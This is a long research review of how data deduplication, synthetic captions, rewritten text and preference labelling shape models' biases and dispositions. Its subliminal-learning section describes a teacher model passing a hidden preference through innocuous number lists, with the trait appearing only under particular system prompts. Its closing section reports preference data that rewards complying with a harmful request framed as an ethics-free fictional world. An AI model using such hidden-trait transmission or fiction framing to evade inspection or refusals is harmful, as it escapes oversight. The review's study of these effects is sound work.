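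Suppose 100 distinct documents express one view and each appears five times, while 500 distinct documents express another view and each appears once. Each view accounts for 500 documents, or 50% of the total. After exact deduplication, the first view accounts for 100 of the 600 remaining documents, or about 17%. Deduplication has the same effect on the mix here as a filter that keeps 20% of the first group and 100% of the second.

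Semantic deduplication can reverse this result. Suppose the first view's 100 copied originals all make different points, while the second view's 500 single documents contain only 50 distinct arguments, each put by ten people in their own words. Keeping one document per argument would leave 100 documents for the first view and 50 for the second, so the first view would rise from 50% to 67%. A reader who knows only that a company "deduplicated" its data therefore can't tell which view gained.

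Developers also have to choose which copy to keep. Penedo and colleagues picked one at random. NVIDIA's *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes semantic deduplication that removed about 30% of the training videos and kept the highest-resolution video from each set of duplicates. Semantic duplicates can be different recordings of similar scenes, so this rule may favour professional footage over phone videos.

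### Whether repetition is noise or evidence

The argument for treating copies as noise is that many of them don't reflect what people think. Lee and colleagues found that much of the near-duplicate text in C4 was computer-generated, such as flight adverts that differed only in places and dates. One cluster of near-duplicates contained 250,933 documents. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that Common Crawl often revisits pages that have not changed, in which case the number of copies depends on the crawler's schedule. People rarely express an idea in identical words unless one of them is copying, so five copies of a text are much weaker evidence of what people think than five texts written separately.

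However, people often copy text by choice. They may repost a complaint because they agree with it, and several news sites may run the same agency story because their editors all think it worth running.

Experiments with FineWeb, a web dataset of 15 trillion tokens, show that the number of copies carries some information. Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated across all 96 Common Crawl snapshots, starting with the newest. This removed up to 90% of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens. A model trained on 350 billion of them did little better on benchmarks than one trained without deduplication. They then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens. A model trained on 350 billion of these did clearly better.

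To find out why, they trained two models on text from a 2013 snapshot. One used the text that had survived deduplication across snapshots, and the other used the text that had been removed, after deduplicating it by itself. The model trained on the removed text did better. The surviving text contained more adverts, lists of keywords and bad formatting. Good pages had tended to reappear in later snapshots, so deduplication had removed them from this one, while junk that appeared only once stayed.

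The *FineWeb2* (2025) pipeline, which extends the work to over 1,000 languages, deduplicates across all snapshots but records the size of each cluster of duplicates. In most of the languages checked, quality filters rejected pages with no copies and pages with very many copies more often than pages with a moderate number of copies. The pipeline therefore repeats documents up to ten times, with the most repeats for the cluster sizes that the filters rejected least. This generally improved benchmark scores.

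These results concern quality as measured by filters and benchmarks, not how many people hold a view. Reposts by different people are evidence of how common an opinion is, but repeat crawls of an unchanged page are not. Deduplicating within each snapshot treats them in nearly the opposite way, since it merges reposts found in the same crawl but can count one unchanged page up to 96 times if the crawler keeps returning to it. Keeping one document per web address would have fixed the repeat counting, but Penedo and colleagues tried this and dropped it because benchmark scores fell. Their choice was reasonable for their purpose, but it gives extra weight to whoever keeps pages online for years, and a landlords' association is probably more likely to do that than a tenant with a grievance.

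The test may also understate the harm from copies. In a simulation with 100 identical snapshots, a sample of 1 billion tokens contained almost no repeats. A sample of 350 billion tokens out of 20 trillion would contain each document 1.75 times on average, but a company training on the full dataset would use each one 100 times.

### Memorisation

A model's tendency to recite its training text is a disposition, though not a value preference, and there is good evidence that deduplication changes it. Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on three versions of C4: the original, one without near-duplicate documents, and one without repeated passages. Each model then wrote 100,000 texts with no prompt. The table shows the percentage of tokens that belonged to a passage of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from the training data:

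| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| No near-duplicate documents | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| No repeated passages | 0.14% | 0.17% |

A tenfold drop is far larger than one would expect from differences between random seeds, even though only one model of this size was trained on each dataset. Training on the deduplicated data also did not make the models generally worse at predicting text. When given the start of a duplicated training document, the model trained on the original data produced nearly the same continuation more than 40% of the time.

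Lee and colleagues point out one possible drawback of deduplication, though they did not study its drawbacks. Attributions often recur across documents, so removing repeated passages could remove the attribution and leave the claim. A model might then learn to reproduce an association's talking point as fact.

### An experiment on social bias

The most direct test of deduplication's effect on social bias uses image models. Slyman and colleagues trained three CLIP-style models on versions of LAION-400M, a set of image-caption pairs from the web. One used all of the roughly 375 million pairs still available, another the half left by SemDeDup, and the third a half chosen by their own method, FairDeDup. On six common benchmarks, the deduplicated models scored within 0.8 percentage points of the full-data model.

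They then tested the models on nearly 50,000 pictures of people in 52 roles, such as doctor. If a model recognises 80% of doctors who look masculine and 70% of those who look feminine, the gap is 10 points. The table shows the average gap across roles and the gap for the worst role, in percentage points:

| Groups compared | Gap | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine | Average | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
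| | Worst role | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Lighter and darker skin | Average | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| | Worst role | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and younger | Average | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| | Worst role | 26.8 | 23.0 | 22.5 |
| Middle-aged and older | Average | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
| | Worst role | 25.2 | 24.8 | 15.3 |

SemDeDup increased both gender gaps, had mixed effects for skin tone, and slightly reduced the age gaps.

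Another test measured something closer to a disposition. The researchers had the models search a set of face photographs for captions such as "a photo of a smart person" and checked who appeared in the top 1,000 results. For models trained on the full data, the favoured gender typically exceeded its proportional share by about 13%. This rose to 17% with SemDeDup but was 13% with FairDeDup. For race, SemDeDup reduced the most favoured group's advantage but left the least favoured group worse off.

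FairDeDup changes only the choice of which duplicate to keep. The user lists groups that the data should represent, in this case 110 descriptions such as "old Indian woman". Within each cluster, the program tracks how closely the images kept so far match each description. From the next set of duplicates, it keeps the image that best matches the least represented description. The method cannot do much if the clustering has put male and female dancers in separate clusters. To apply it to opinions, someone would have to write the list of views that the data should represent.

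Slyman and colleagues applied both methods to a smaller set of labelled images to check their effect on the data. The share of people not labelled masculine fell from 32.9% to 31.9% with SemDeDup and to 32.3% with FairDeDup. These shifts are small, and nobody measured the corresponding shifts in LAION-400M.

The evidence that deduplication worsened gender bias is suggestive but not strong. The two tests agree, but the average gender gap rose by only 0.9 points, and the results come from one model per dataset. All three models also went through their data 16 times, so the deduplicated ones trained for only half as many steps, and some of their differences from the full-data model may come from shorter training. This does not affect the comparison between SemDeDup and FairDeDup, since both models had the shorter training.

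### Values in language models

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate the effect of deduplication on a language model's values. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It measures how often models prefer a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, using 25 models that differ only in their training data. The models come from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), which lists deduplication among the things that vary but describes no two datasets that differ only in deduplication.

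Magnusson and colleagues describe the Falcon dataset as more aggressively filtered and deduplicated than C4. Models trained on Falcon and C4 preferred the stereotyped sentence 58.3% and 58.2% of the time, respectively, on one benchmark, and 61.6% and 60.7% on another. These differences are well within the margins of error, which hints that deduplication has little effect on this preference. But the datasets also cover different years and were filtered differently, so opposite effects could have cancelled out.

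*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that small models were clearly less biased when their training data also included a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word. Duplicating the same number of random sentences reduced bias only slightly. Random duplication leaves the proportions of the data about the same, so the content of the copies seems to matter more than repetition itself.

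The effect of deduplication on values is therefore an inference. The best support for it is another result from Yahia and colleagues, who found that models tend to prefer a stereotype more strongly when its words occur together more often in the training data. Deduplication changes those counts, but how far it would move a model's opinions is much less clear. If it cuts a view from 50% of documents to 17%, the view's share of the model's answers might fall by less, because five copies of one text may mainly teach the model to recite that text. The share might also fall by more, if post-training amplifies whichever view is in the majority.

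## Synthetic captions and machine-written training text

Besides filtering and deduplicating existing text, developers have models write new text to replace what the crawler found. This can introduce measurement errors as well as representation errors. Image captions are the easiest case to study because the image stays the same while the text changes.

### Why developers replace web captions

The text next to an image on the web often describes it poorly. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, OpenAI's report on the image generator DALL-E 3, Betker, Goh and colleagues write that such text tends to leave out background objects, the number, position and colours of things, and any writing in the picture. Some of it is advertising, such as the words "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk" that came with a photograph of a bathtub.

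CLIP filtering removes mismatched image-text pairs, discarding the image along with the text. In *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues (2023) note that filters discard 60% to 90% of the pairs in a collection, regardless of how useful the images are. Developers can keep an image by replacing its mismatched text with a synthetic caption.

A captioning model is a language model that also receives an image. In the DALL-E 3 pipeline, CLIP turns the image $i$ into a list of numbers $F(i)$, and the captioner learns to predict each token $t_j$ of the caption from those numbers and the tokens before it. In simplified form, training maximises

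$$L(t,i)=\sum_j \log P\big(t_j \mid t_1,\dots,t_{j-1};\,F(i)\big).$$

A captioner trained only on web captions learns to leave out the details that those captions omit. Betker and colleagues therefore fine-tuned theirs on a small set of purpose-written captions. One version of this set described only the main subject of each image, and another also covered the surroundings, colours, style and visible text. The choice between them affects what the captioner mentions in every caption it writes.

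### What a caption records

A caption is a measurement of an image, so it can be incomplete or wrong. Li, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, wrote new captions for about 1.3 billion web images. One of the images shows a bird:

| | Web text | Synthetic caption |
|---|---|---|
| Content | "Western Kingbird" | A small grey and yellow bird with a black beak, on a brown branch |
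| What a model could learn | What this species looks like | What beaks, branches and these colours look like |
| What is missing | Everything visible except the bird | The name of the species |

Both texts are accurate. But if every picture of a kingbird had the second kind of caption, an image generator could draw the bird from a description but could not draw it from its name.

Captioners also tend to leave out place and purpose. In the same collection, the web text for a beach photograph names Siesta Key in Florida, while the synthetic caption describes a bustling beach with a lively atmosphere. The location would be hard to recover later. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) tested models that locate photographs directly and found them inadequate, so it inferred countries from the captions instead. In an example from *Stretching Each Dollar* (2024), the original caption is "Blood Donor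 Cats", and the synthetic one describes a cat with a white nose and whiskers, looking up.

Other errors come from guessing. Betker and colleagues found that their captioner often invented a species for botanical drawings, even when the correct name was written on the drawing. *ROVI* (2025) reports that captioners add moods, such as "a sense of disrepair and desolation", and that about half of the instructions to its captioner forbade speculation and the copying of visible text. Gender labels can also be guesses. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, trained a classifier to label the gender of people in images, and it sometimes relied on clothing when most of the person was hidden.

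Some caption errors arise only when pipeline stages are combined. *i1* (2026) points out that if the captioner receives the whole image and the pipeline then crops it for training, the caption may describe objects that the crop removed.

### Effects on accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP-style models on web captions, on captions by a model called BLIP2, and on mixtures. Within each pool size, all models trained for the same number of steps. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, a test of naming what is in a photograph:

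| Training captions | Pool of 128 million pairs | Pool of 1.28 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Web, unfiltered | 17.6% | 45.9% |
| Synthetic, unfiltered | 28.1% | 48.7% |
| Web, best-matching 30% | 27.3% | 57.8% |
| Web for the best 30%, filtered synthetic for the rest | 31.7% | 59.8% |

Synthetic captions alone did slightly better than filtered web captions in the smaller pool and much worse in the larger one. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that synthetic captions fall behind because their variety is limited. As the number of captions grows, synthetic captions add distinct three-word sequences more slowly than web captions do. Training the captioner to do well on a standard captioning benchmark also made its captions less varied, and using captions from that version lowered ImageNet accuracy from 28.1% to 22.7%.

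Synthetic captions had a clearer advantage in retrieval, the task of finding the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. In the smaller pool, the average retrieval score rose from 13.2% with unfiltered web captions to 41.7% with unfiltered synthetic ones.

Li and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied the share of web captions in a mixture:

| Share of web captions | ImageNet accuracy | Finding the caption for an image |
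|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.0% | 53.0% |
| 10% | 58.4% | 60.9% |
| 50% | 67.2% | 61.9% |
| 100% | 69.7% | 57.3% |

The 36.0% is probably low mainly because a model trained only on long captions handles short ones badly. Missing names, as with the kingbird, are probably a smaller cause. Li and colleagues also trained a model on the two captions joined together, which restores the names, and it reached only 43.3%. Using the web caption by itself for a tenth of the examples helped far more.

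Image generators adapt to long captions in a similar way. Betker and colleagues trained generators that differed only in their captions, and those trained on 95% synthetic captions produced images that matched the prompts better, as measured by CLIP. The gain was slight for ordinary prompts and large for long, descriptive ones. They conclude that synthetic captions have "no downside", which is too strong for a test that measured only the match between image and text. Li and colleagues also measured the distance between generated and real images. Replacing all the web captions with synthetic ones improved this distance from 36.2 to 27.8 with long prompts, but worsened it from 32.5 to 37.6 with ordinary short prompts.

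OpenAI had GPT-4 expand short prompts before DALL-E 3 received them. In one example, GPT-4 added a sunlit field and tattered clothing to a request for a bird scaring a scarecrow. If DALL-E 3's pictures are unusually sunny, the cause could be its training captions or GPT-4's additions. Running DALL-E 3 on unexpanded prompts would help separate the two.

DALL-E 3 is also unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of". Betker and colleagues blame the captioner, which has the same fault. This explanation is plausible, but they did not report training a matched model on captions with the positions corrected.

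### Effects on social and cultural associations

Captions can make a model more accurate and also change what it associates with men, women or particular places. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) compared short human-written captions with three kinds of machine-enriched captions for the same images. The researchers fine-tuned a captioning model separately on each set and had each version describe new images.

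One of their measures, the gender-clue score, is how much better a classifier can guess a person's gender from the captions than from human-written ones. Another is the percentage of captions that mention an object absent from the image:

| Training captions | Average length in tokens | Gender-clue score, training captions | Gender-clue score, model's captions | Absent objects, training captions | Absent objects, model's captions |
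|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 11 | 0 | 5.5 | 0% | 4.7% |
| CapsFusion | 17 | 1.2 | 6.3 | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| FuseCap | 40 | 14.3 | 17.3 | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| ShareGPT4V | 166 | 17.4 | 14.3 | 20.7% | 21.5% |

The model trained on ShareGPT4V mentioned absent objects more than four times as often as the one trained on human captions, which is good evidence that the captions changed the model. This comparison is more informative than comparing each model with its own training captions. Hirota and colleagues emphasise that models amplify the bias in their training captions, but the figure also rose from 0 in the human captions to 5.5 in the model trained on them, so the rise isn't specific to enriched captions.

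The evidence on gender is weaker. A 166-token caption contains more clues to a person's gender than an 11-token one, even if every clue is accurate. Mistakes such as calling a woman a man rose only from 3.1% to between 3.4% and 4.8%.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested gender associations by having their models classify photographs of faces. The model trained on filtered web captions was right for 88.8% of white men and 47.1% of white women. With synthetic captions, the figures were 73.7% and 70.8%. They describe this as a smaller gap between the sexes, which is true for most groups. But the gap reversed for East Asian faces. The web-caption model was right for 81.3% of men and 56.8% of women, while the synthetic-caption model was right for 64.0% of men and 78.4% of women. The synthetic-caption model seems more inclined to answer "female", rather than simply better at telling men from women.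 Each model also trained on the images that best matched its type of caption, so the difference may come partly from the images.

New captions may also remove harmful associations. Girrbach and colleagues found that LAION-400M, the set of web images in the deduplication experiment, pairs images of men, and of people who look Black or Middle Eastern, with crime-related text more often than expected. When they had a model describe the people in these images, few of its captions contained crime-related words, and their tone was positive overall. They also found that counts of how often each gender appears with certain words predict 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models trained on the data. If that relationship is causal, replacing the captions should change the models' bias, though not necessarily for the better.

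Synthetic captions are also weak on cultural detail. *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?* (2025) found that models wrote reasonably accurate English captions for images from Southeast Asia but did worse than people on cultural accuracy, and much worse in local languages. A developer who checked only the English captions could miss most of this problem.

Repeated training on synthetic data can also shift associations for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the captions. In *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse* (2025), an image generator trained on its own output for ten generations produced more and more images of women. Reducing the images' colour saturation after each generation made this shift smaller, so colour was partly the cause. The variance of the captioning model's captions rose, though one might expect it to fall.

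### Rewritten web text and model-written answers

Language models can rewrite web pages, much as captioning models describe images. If a company has a model turn a forum thread about rent control into clean paragraphs, the new version may keep every argument but omit that one writer had just been evicted, or it may turn a tenant's sarcasm into a sincere defence of landlords. Rewriting changes the thread's content, whereas a filter would only have kept or dropped the whole thread.

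A single rewriter also leaves its own patterns in everything it rewrites. *I Can't Believe There's No Images!* (2022) describes a captioning model that picked up words such as "pictured" and "cityscape" from training captions written by OpenAI's Curie. People almost never used these words in the comparison set. The losses may accumulate over many rounds of rewriting. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) cites Guo and colleagues' finding that language models trained on synthetic text over several generations lost variety in vocabulary, grammar and meaning.

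In fine-tuning data, a model often writes the entire answer, as GPT-4.1 did for Olmo 3. Developers can read a sample of the answers to see whether they favour one side. But a model may also pass on a disposition through text that appears unrelated to that disposition.

### Subliminal learning

In one experiment, a copy of a model, the teacher, is instructed to love cats and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. A program removes every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. A second copy, the student, trains on the remaining lists without the instruction. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal far more often than before. Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and tests when the effect occurs.

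Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. They did not find it when the teacher and student had different base models. One possible explanation is that the instruction to love cats also slightly changes which digits the teacher tends to produce. Because the student has the same parameters as the teacher, adjusting them to match those digits can also make it prefer cats. In another model, the same digits would not be connected to cats in this way.

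Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They used LoRA, a method that freezes a model's original weights $W_0$ and trains only a small correction:

$$W = W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

$B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, so the rank $r$ limits how complex the correction can be, and $\alpha$ sets its size. When the teacher favored wolves, the student mentioned them in 20.8% of its answers at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512, compared with 8.9% for the untouched model. Training all the weights removed the effect for the animals tested.

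The system prompt mattered just as much. Those students were trained and tested with Qwen's standard system prompt, a short text that tells the model what it is. When the test omitted that prompt, the rank-32 student mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time. But when the prompt called the model ChatGPT in both training and testing, the rate reached 97.9% at rank 8. A developer could test a model under one prompt, find no sign of the preference, and release the model under another prompt that brings it out.

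Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA, which fairly describes their results on open models. This explanation may not apply to the most consistent results, which came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, because OpenAI does not publish how that service trains models. LoRA is common in commercial fine-tuning, so an effect limited to it could still matter in practice. Nief and colleagues' results give less reason to worry about subliminal learning in pretraining, which trains all of a model's weights.

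Reading the examples would not reveal the cause, because each one is an ordinary list of numbers. The signal is in the few places where the teacher chose a different digit than the student would have. According to Nief and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues removed the effect by leaving those places out of training. To find them, an investigator needs to know which model wrote the data and under what instructions. The investigator can then also have the same model write the lists again without the instruction, train a second student on them, and compare the two students.

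### Tracing which models shaped the data

Developers often lack this information, even about their own models. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) presents ModSleuth, a system that reconstructs it from public documents. Its AI agent collects a model's technical report, data descriptions and code, and works out which names refer to the same model or dataset. ModSleuth then records each dependency with the passage that supports it, and repeats the process for every model and dataset it finds.

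The result is a dependency graph, a map of which models and datasets contributed to which others. A dependency is direct if it affects the finished model's training or weights, as when another model writes, filters or rewrites its data. The data used to train a filter also counts as a direct dependency. A dependency is indirect if it only influences the developers' decisions, as when they use another model to evaluate theirs.

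Adhikesaven and colleagues applied ModSleuth to four well-documented releases, including Olmo 3. ModSleuth found 1,060 dependencies that a second AI system confirmed against the sources, compared with 314 for the best general-purpose system given a single prompt. Separate searches of earlier models and datasets brought the total to 1,654. Of these, 350 involved operations on training data, such as writing or filtering it, and only 28 involved reusing another model's weights. Someone who asked only which model a chatbot started from would therefore miss most of the ways other models shaped it.

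Some models influenced others indirectly. SmolLM3, a small open model, was trained on FineMath, a set of mathematical web pages. A classifier trained on labels from Llama-3-70B-Instruct selected those pages. SmolLM3's description does not mention Llama as a source, but Llama's labels helped determine which pages SmolLM3 was trained on, although Llama wrote none of them.

The graph includes only the dependencies that developers have disclosed, so its count is a lower bound, and a model whose developer discloses little may appear to have few. The number of links also does not measure influence, because one model that writes every fine-tuning answer may matter more than fifty that each filter a minor dataset.

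The graph is most useful for choosing which experiments to run. For example, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answers for Olmo 3's preference optimisation and also judged answers during reinforcement learning. Replacing it in only one of these roles could leave a habit learned from Qwen unchanged, so the developers would also need to test replacing it in both.

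## Labels and preference judgements

Preference optimisation needs a person or a model to decide which of two answers is better. Suppose a company asks people to choose between two answers to "Should my city introduce rent control?" The company first decides whom to ask (tenants, landlords or whoever signs up to a crowdsourcing site) and what to tell them to look for. It also decides whether to show both answers on one screen, which to show first, and whether to offer "about equal" as an option. If three people judge each pair, the company needs a rule for disagreements, such as going with the majority. Any of these decisions can change the label even if the answers stay the same.

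### What averaging removes

Write $Y_{ij}$ for the score that labeller $i$ gives to item $j$. A simple model of measurement is

$$Y_{ij} = \mu_j + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $\mu_j$ is the item's true value, $b_i$ is the labeller's bias, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise, for instance from tiredness.

Suppose an answer deserves 60 points out of 100. Labellers follow an instruction to reward official documents, which adds 10 points to each of their scores for this answer. Their scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 20. The average of four labellers' scores has a standard error of 10, and the average of 100 labellers' scores has a standard error of 2. Both averages centre on 70, so hiring more labellers reduces the random error but leaves the 10-point bias.

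When labellers compare two answers, a bias that affects both equally cancels out. For example, a harsh labeller who takes 10 points off every answer still ranks them in the same order. But an instruction about citing official documents still affects the comparison if only one of the answers cites them.

The model also assumes that each item has a true value. Suppose 60% of tenants but only 20% of landlords find a joke about tenants offensive, and nobody has made a mistake. If the labellers are half tenants and half landlords, 40% of them will call the joke offensive. If four in five are tenants, 52% will. With enough labellers, a majority vote turns this 12-point difference into opposite labels, so choosing the labellers is part of choosing the target.

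### Five layouts for one task

Survey researchers have known for decades that the layout of a questionnaire can change the answers. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested whether it also changes models trained on those answers. They asked people whether each of 3,000 tweets contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. They randomly assigned 917 labellers to five versions of the task, which differed only in how they arranged the two questions. Each tweet received three labels per version:

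| Version | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

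The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, perhaps because people stop once they have ticked one box. Kern and colleagues suspect this layout is also the most common because it takes the fewest clicks. When labellers went through all their tweets twice, they answered yes less often to whichever question came second, possibly because they were tired.

Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict the labels from each version, using ten random seeds. The choice of version had a modest effect on accuracy. On test labels pooled from all five versions, the classifiers for offensive language scored 77.2% when trained on the one-screen labels and between 79.2% and 80.2% when trained on the others.

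Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. For offensive language, the majority labels from different versions had an alpha of 0.63 to 0.74. Classifiers trained on labels from the four multi-screen versions had an alpha of 0.86 to 0.90 with one another, but only 0.68 to 0.75 with the one-screen classifier. This is roughly what the measurement model predicts, because training on thousands of labels averages out much of the noise but keeps any bias common to everyone who used the single screen. For hate speech, no version stood out in this way.

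Classifiers of this kind also filter pretraining data, so the layout of a labelling screen could affect which documents a language model trains on.

### When labellers disagree

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, extend the simple model to separate bad labelling from honest disagreement. They split the error into the difficulty of the item, the labeller's stable tendencies and the circumstances of the moment. They also allow each labeller to have a separate true value,

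$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij},$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is the gap between labeller $i$'s stable interpretation of item $j$ and the shared one.

Separating these parts requires asking the same people more than once, and few datasets include such repeat judgements. Chew and colleagues used a dataset that does. Four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second sentence followed from the first, and explained their choices. Two months later, the same four judged all the labels and explanations without knowing who had written them.

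Whether error rates vary more between items or between labellers depends on how an error is defined. When an error was a departure from the consensus, rates varied more between items (standard deviation 0.74 in log-odds) than between labellers (0.30). When it was a label that the labeller later rejected, rates varied a great deal between labellers (1.19) and hardly at all between items (0.05). Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreement mostly reflects stable differences between people rather than noise around a single truth.

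The evidence suggests this, but it comes from only four people. When they judged one another's labels, the items mattered nearly as much as the judges (0.97 versus 1.08). Chew and colleagues also note that two people who reliably agree may share a shortcut rather than a point of view.

If people disagree about labels because the items are unclear, a company should rewrite the items or the instructions. If they consistently interpret the items differently, it should keep their labels separate, because a majority vote would erase the minority's view.

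In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how language models are affected by who rates their answers, what scale the raters use and how the ratings are combined. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender, then fine-tuned seven models on different versions of the ratings. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote, and a five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than a yes-or-no scale. Training on women's ratings instead of men's improved the toxicity result by 3.4 percentage points.

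Ali and colleagues say that the technical choices had stronger effects than the choice of raters. The figures do not establish this, because 53% is a relative difference and 3.4 points is an absolute one. Keeping every rating may also have an advantage partly because it leaves more data to train on (5,475 ratings, compared with at most 1,761 majority labels).

### Whether the labels record preferences

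Labellers may also have no view on the question they are asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is common in preference data, especially on questions about values. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Many of these people apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. Other people form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

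Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same pattern in PRISM and PluriHarms, two sets of human ratings on 100-point scales. One person in PRISM rated the same reply to "Hello", "Hi there! How can I help you today?", three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. One person in PluriHarms gave the maximum harm rating to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and the minimum to a reworded version.

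These are extreme cases, but milder ones are common. When the same person rated two nearly identical exchanges in PRISM, the scores differed by at least 15 points 20% of the time. For equivalent prompts in PluriHarms, they differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time. (The overall figure for PluriHarms is 36%, but it includes pairs of prompts that differ in meaning.)

Inconsistent choices can still be informative. Someone who picks answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and training on that preference is reasonable. Someone with no preference may pick at random, and random picks cancel out over many labels. If 90% of labels favour A and random errors then reverse a fifth of all labels, 74% still favour A. The log-odds in favour of A fall from 2.2 to 1.0, so a reward model should become about half as confident but still rank A first.

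Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found much the same when training reward models on human preferences after deliberately reversing some of the labels. Reversing about 16% of the labels for a small model, or about 33% for a larger one, halved the average margin between preferred and rejected answers. Yet reversing 10% lowered the share of pairs ranked correctly by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu regards this as hidden damage, which is partly right, since the reward models also became worse at picking the best of many answers as more labels were reversed.

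The effect of labelling errors depends on which pairs they fall on. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal nearly disappeared, but reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. People's choices are probably also least stable on close calls.

In another of Wu's experiments, fifty people chose between two AI answers and then explained their choices. On some trials, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen, and participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. Asking labellers for their reasons is therefore a poor check on their choices. This result is more striking than the previous one, but it is weaker evidence about label quality, because it does not show that the original choices were wrong and ordinary labelling software does not swap the answers.

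Averaging ratings corrects for inconsistent raters only if their inconsistency doesn't push ratings in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent people gave lower harm ratings, with a correlation of −0.65, and that leaving out the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. However, part of the correlation may be mechanical, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering out inconsistent people would improve a reward model. Their request that developers repeat some questions is better supported, since most preference datasets provide no way to check raters' consistency.

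### Preferences assigned by model size

Some preference labels involve no judgement, such as the Olmo 3 labels that always favour the larger model's answer. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule creates a bias that more data cannot remove.

Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in a fraction $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller model in a fraction $p_r$. Someone who looked only at the bullet points could identify the preferred answer with accuracy

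$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If the fractions are 80% and 30%, the accuracy is 75%, whether the dataset has a thousand pairs or a million. A model trained on these pairs can reduce its loss by using more bullet points, even if its answers get no better. The same applies to opinions, so if the larger model sided with landlords more often than the smaller one, the trained model could reduce its loss by siding with landlords.

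Curci and colleagues started from a dataset in which a judge model had ranked answers from many models. They kept the prompts but generated new answers with a single pair of models, repeating this for several pairs. Training a one-billion-parameter model on the original dataset raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 percentage points, while training it on the single-pair versions lowered the score by 0.1 points on average. For most of the models they tested, using more than two models to write the answers restored some of the gain, even without a judge.

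The rule worked better for Olmo 3, though it is unclear why. The preference data for its chat version, part of a collection called Dolci, also include pairs judged by a GPT model. For these pairs, Ettinger and colleagues included answers from weaker models among the candidates and used the worst answer as the rejected one.

### Preferred answers that weakened refusals

Dolci contains about 260,000 preference pairs, too many to read. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what a model would learn from them. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally and sells tools based on this method.

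Bhalla and colleagues ran the pairs through a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had not yet had preference training. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into features that often match recognisable concepts, to find which concepts were more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. From these differences they predicted how training would change the model's answers, then trained it on the pairs with DPO and measured the changes. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much different groups of features changed. For predictions about particular kinds of prompt, the figure was 58%. The prompts for this test came from Dolci, so predictions for unfamiliar prompts may be less accurate.

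In some of the pairs, the preferred answer goes along with a harmful request. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* gives an example in which the prompt describes "Cyberia", a fictional world without ethics, and asks the model to find a dealer who can supply a certain substance. The preferred answer accepts the fiction and responds, while the rejected answer refuses.

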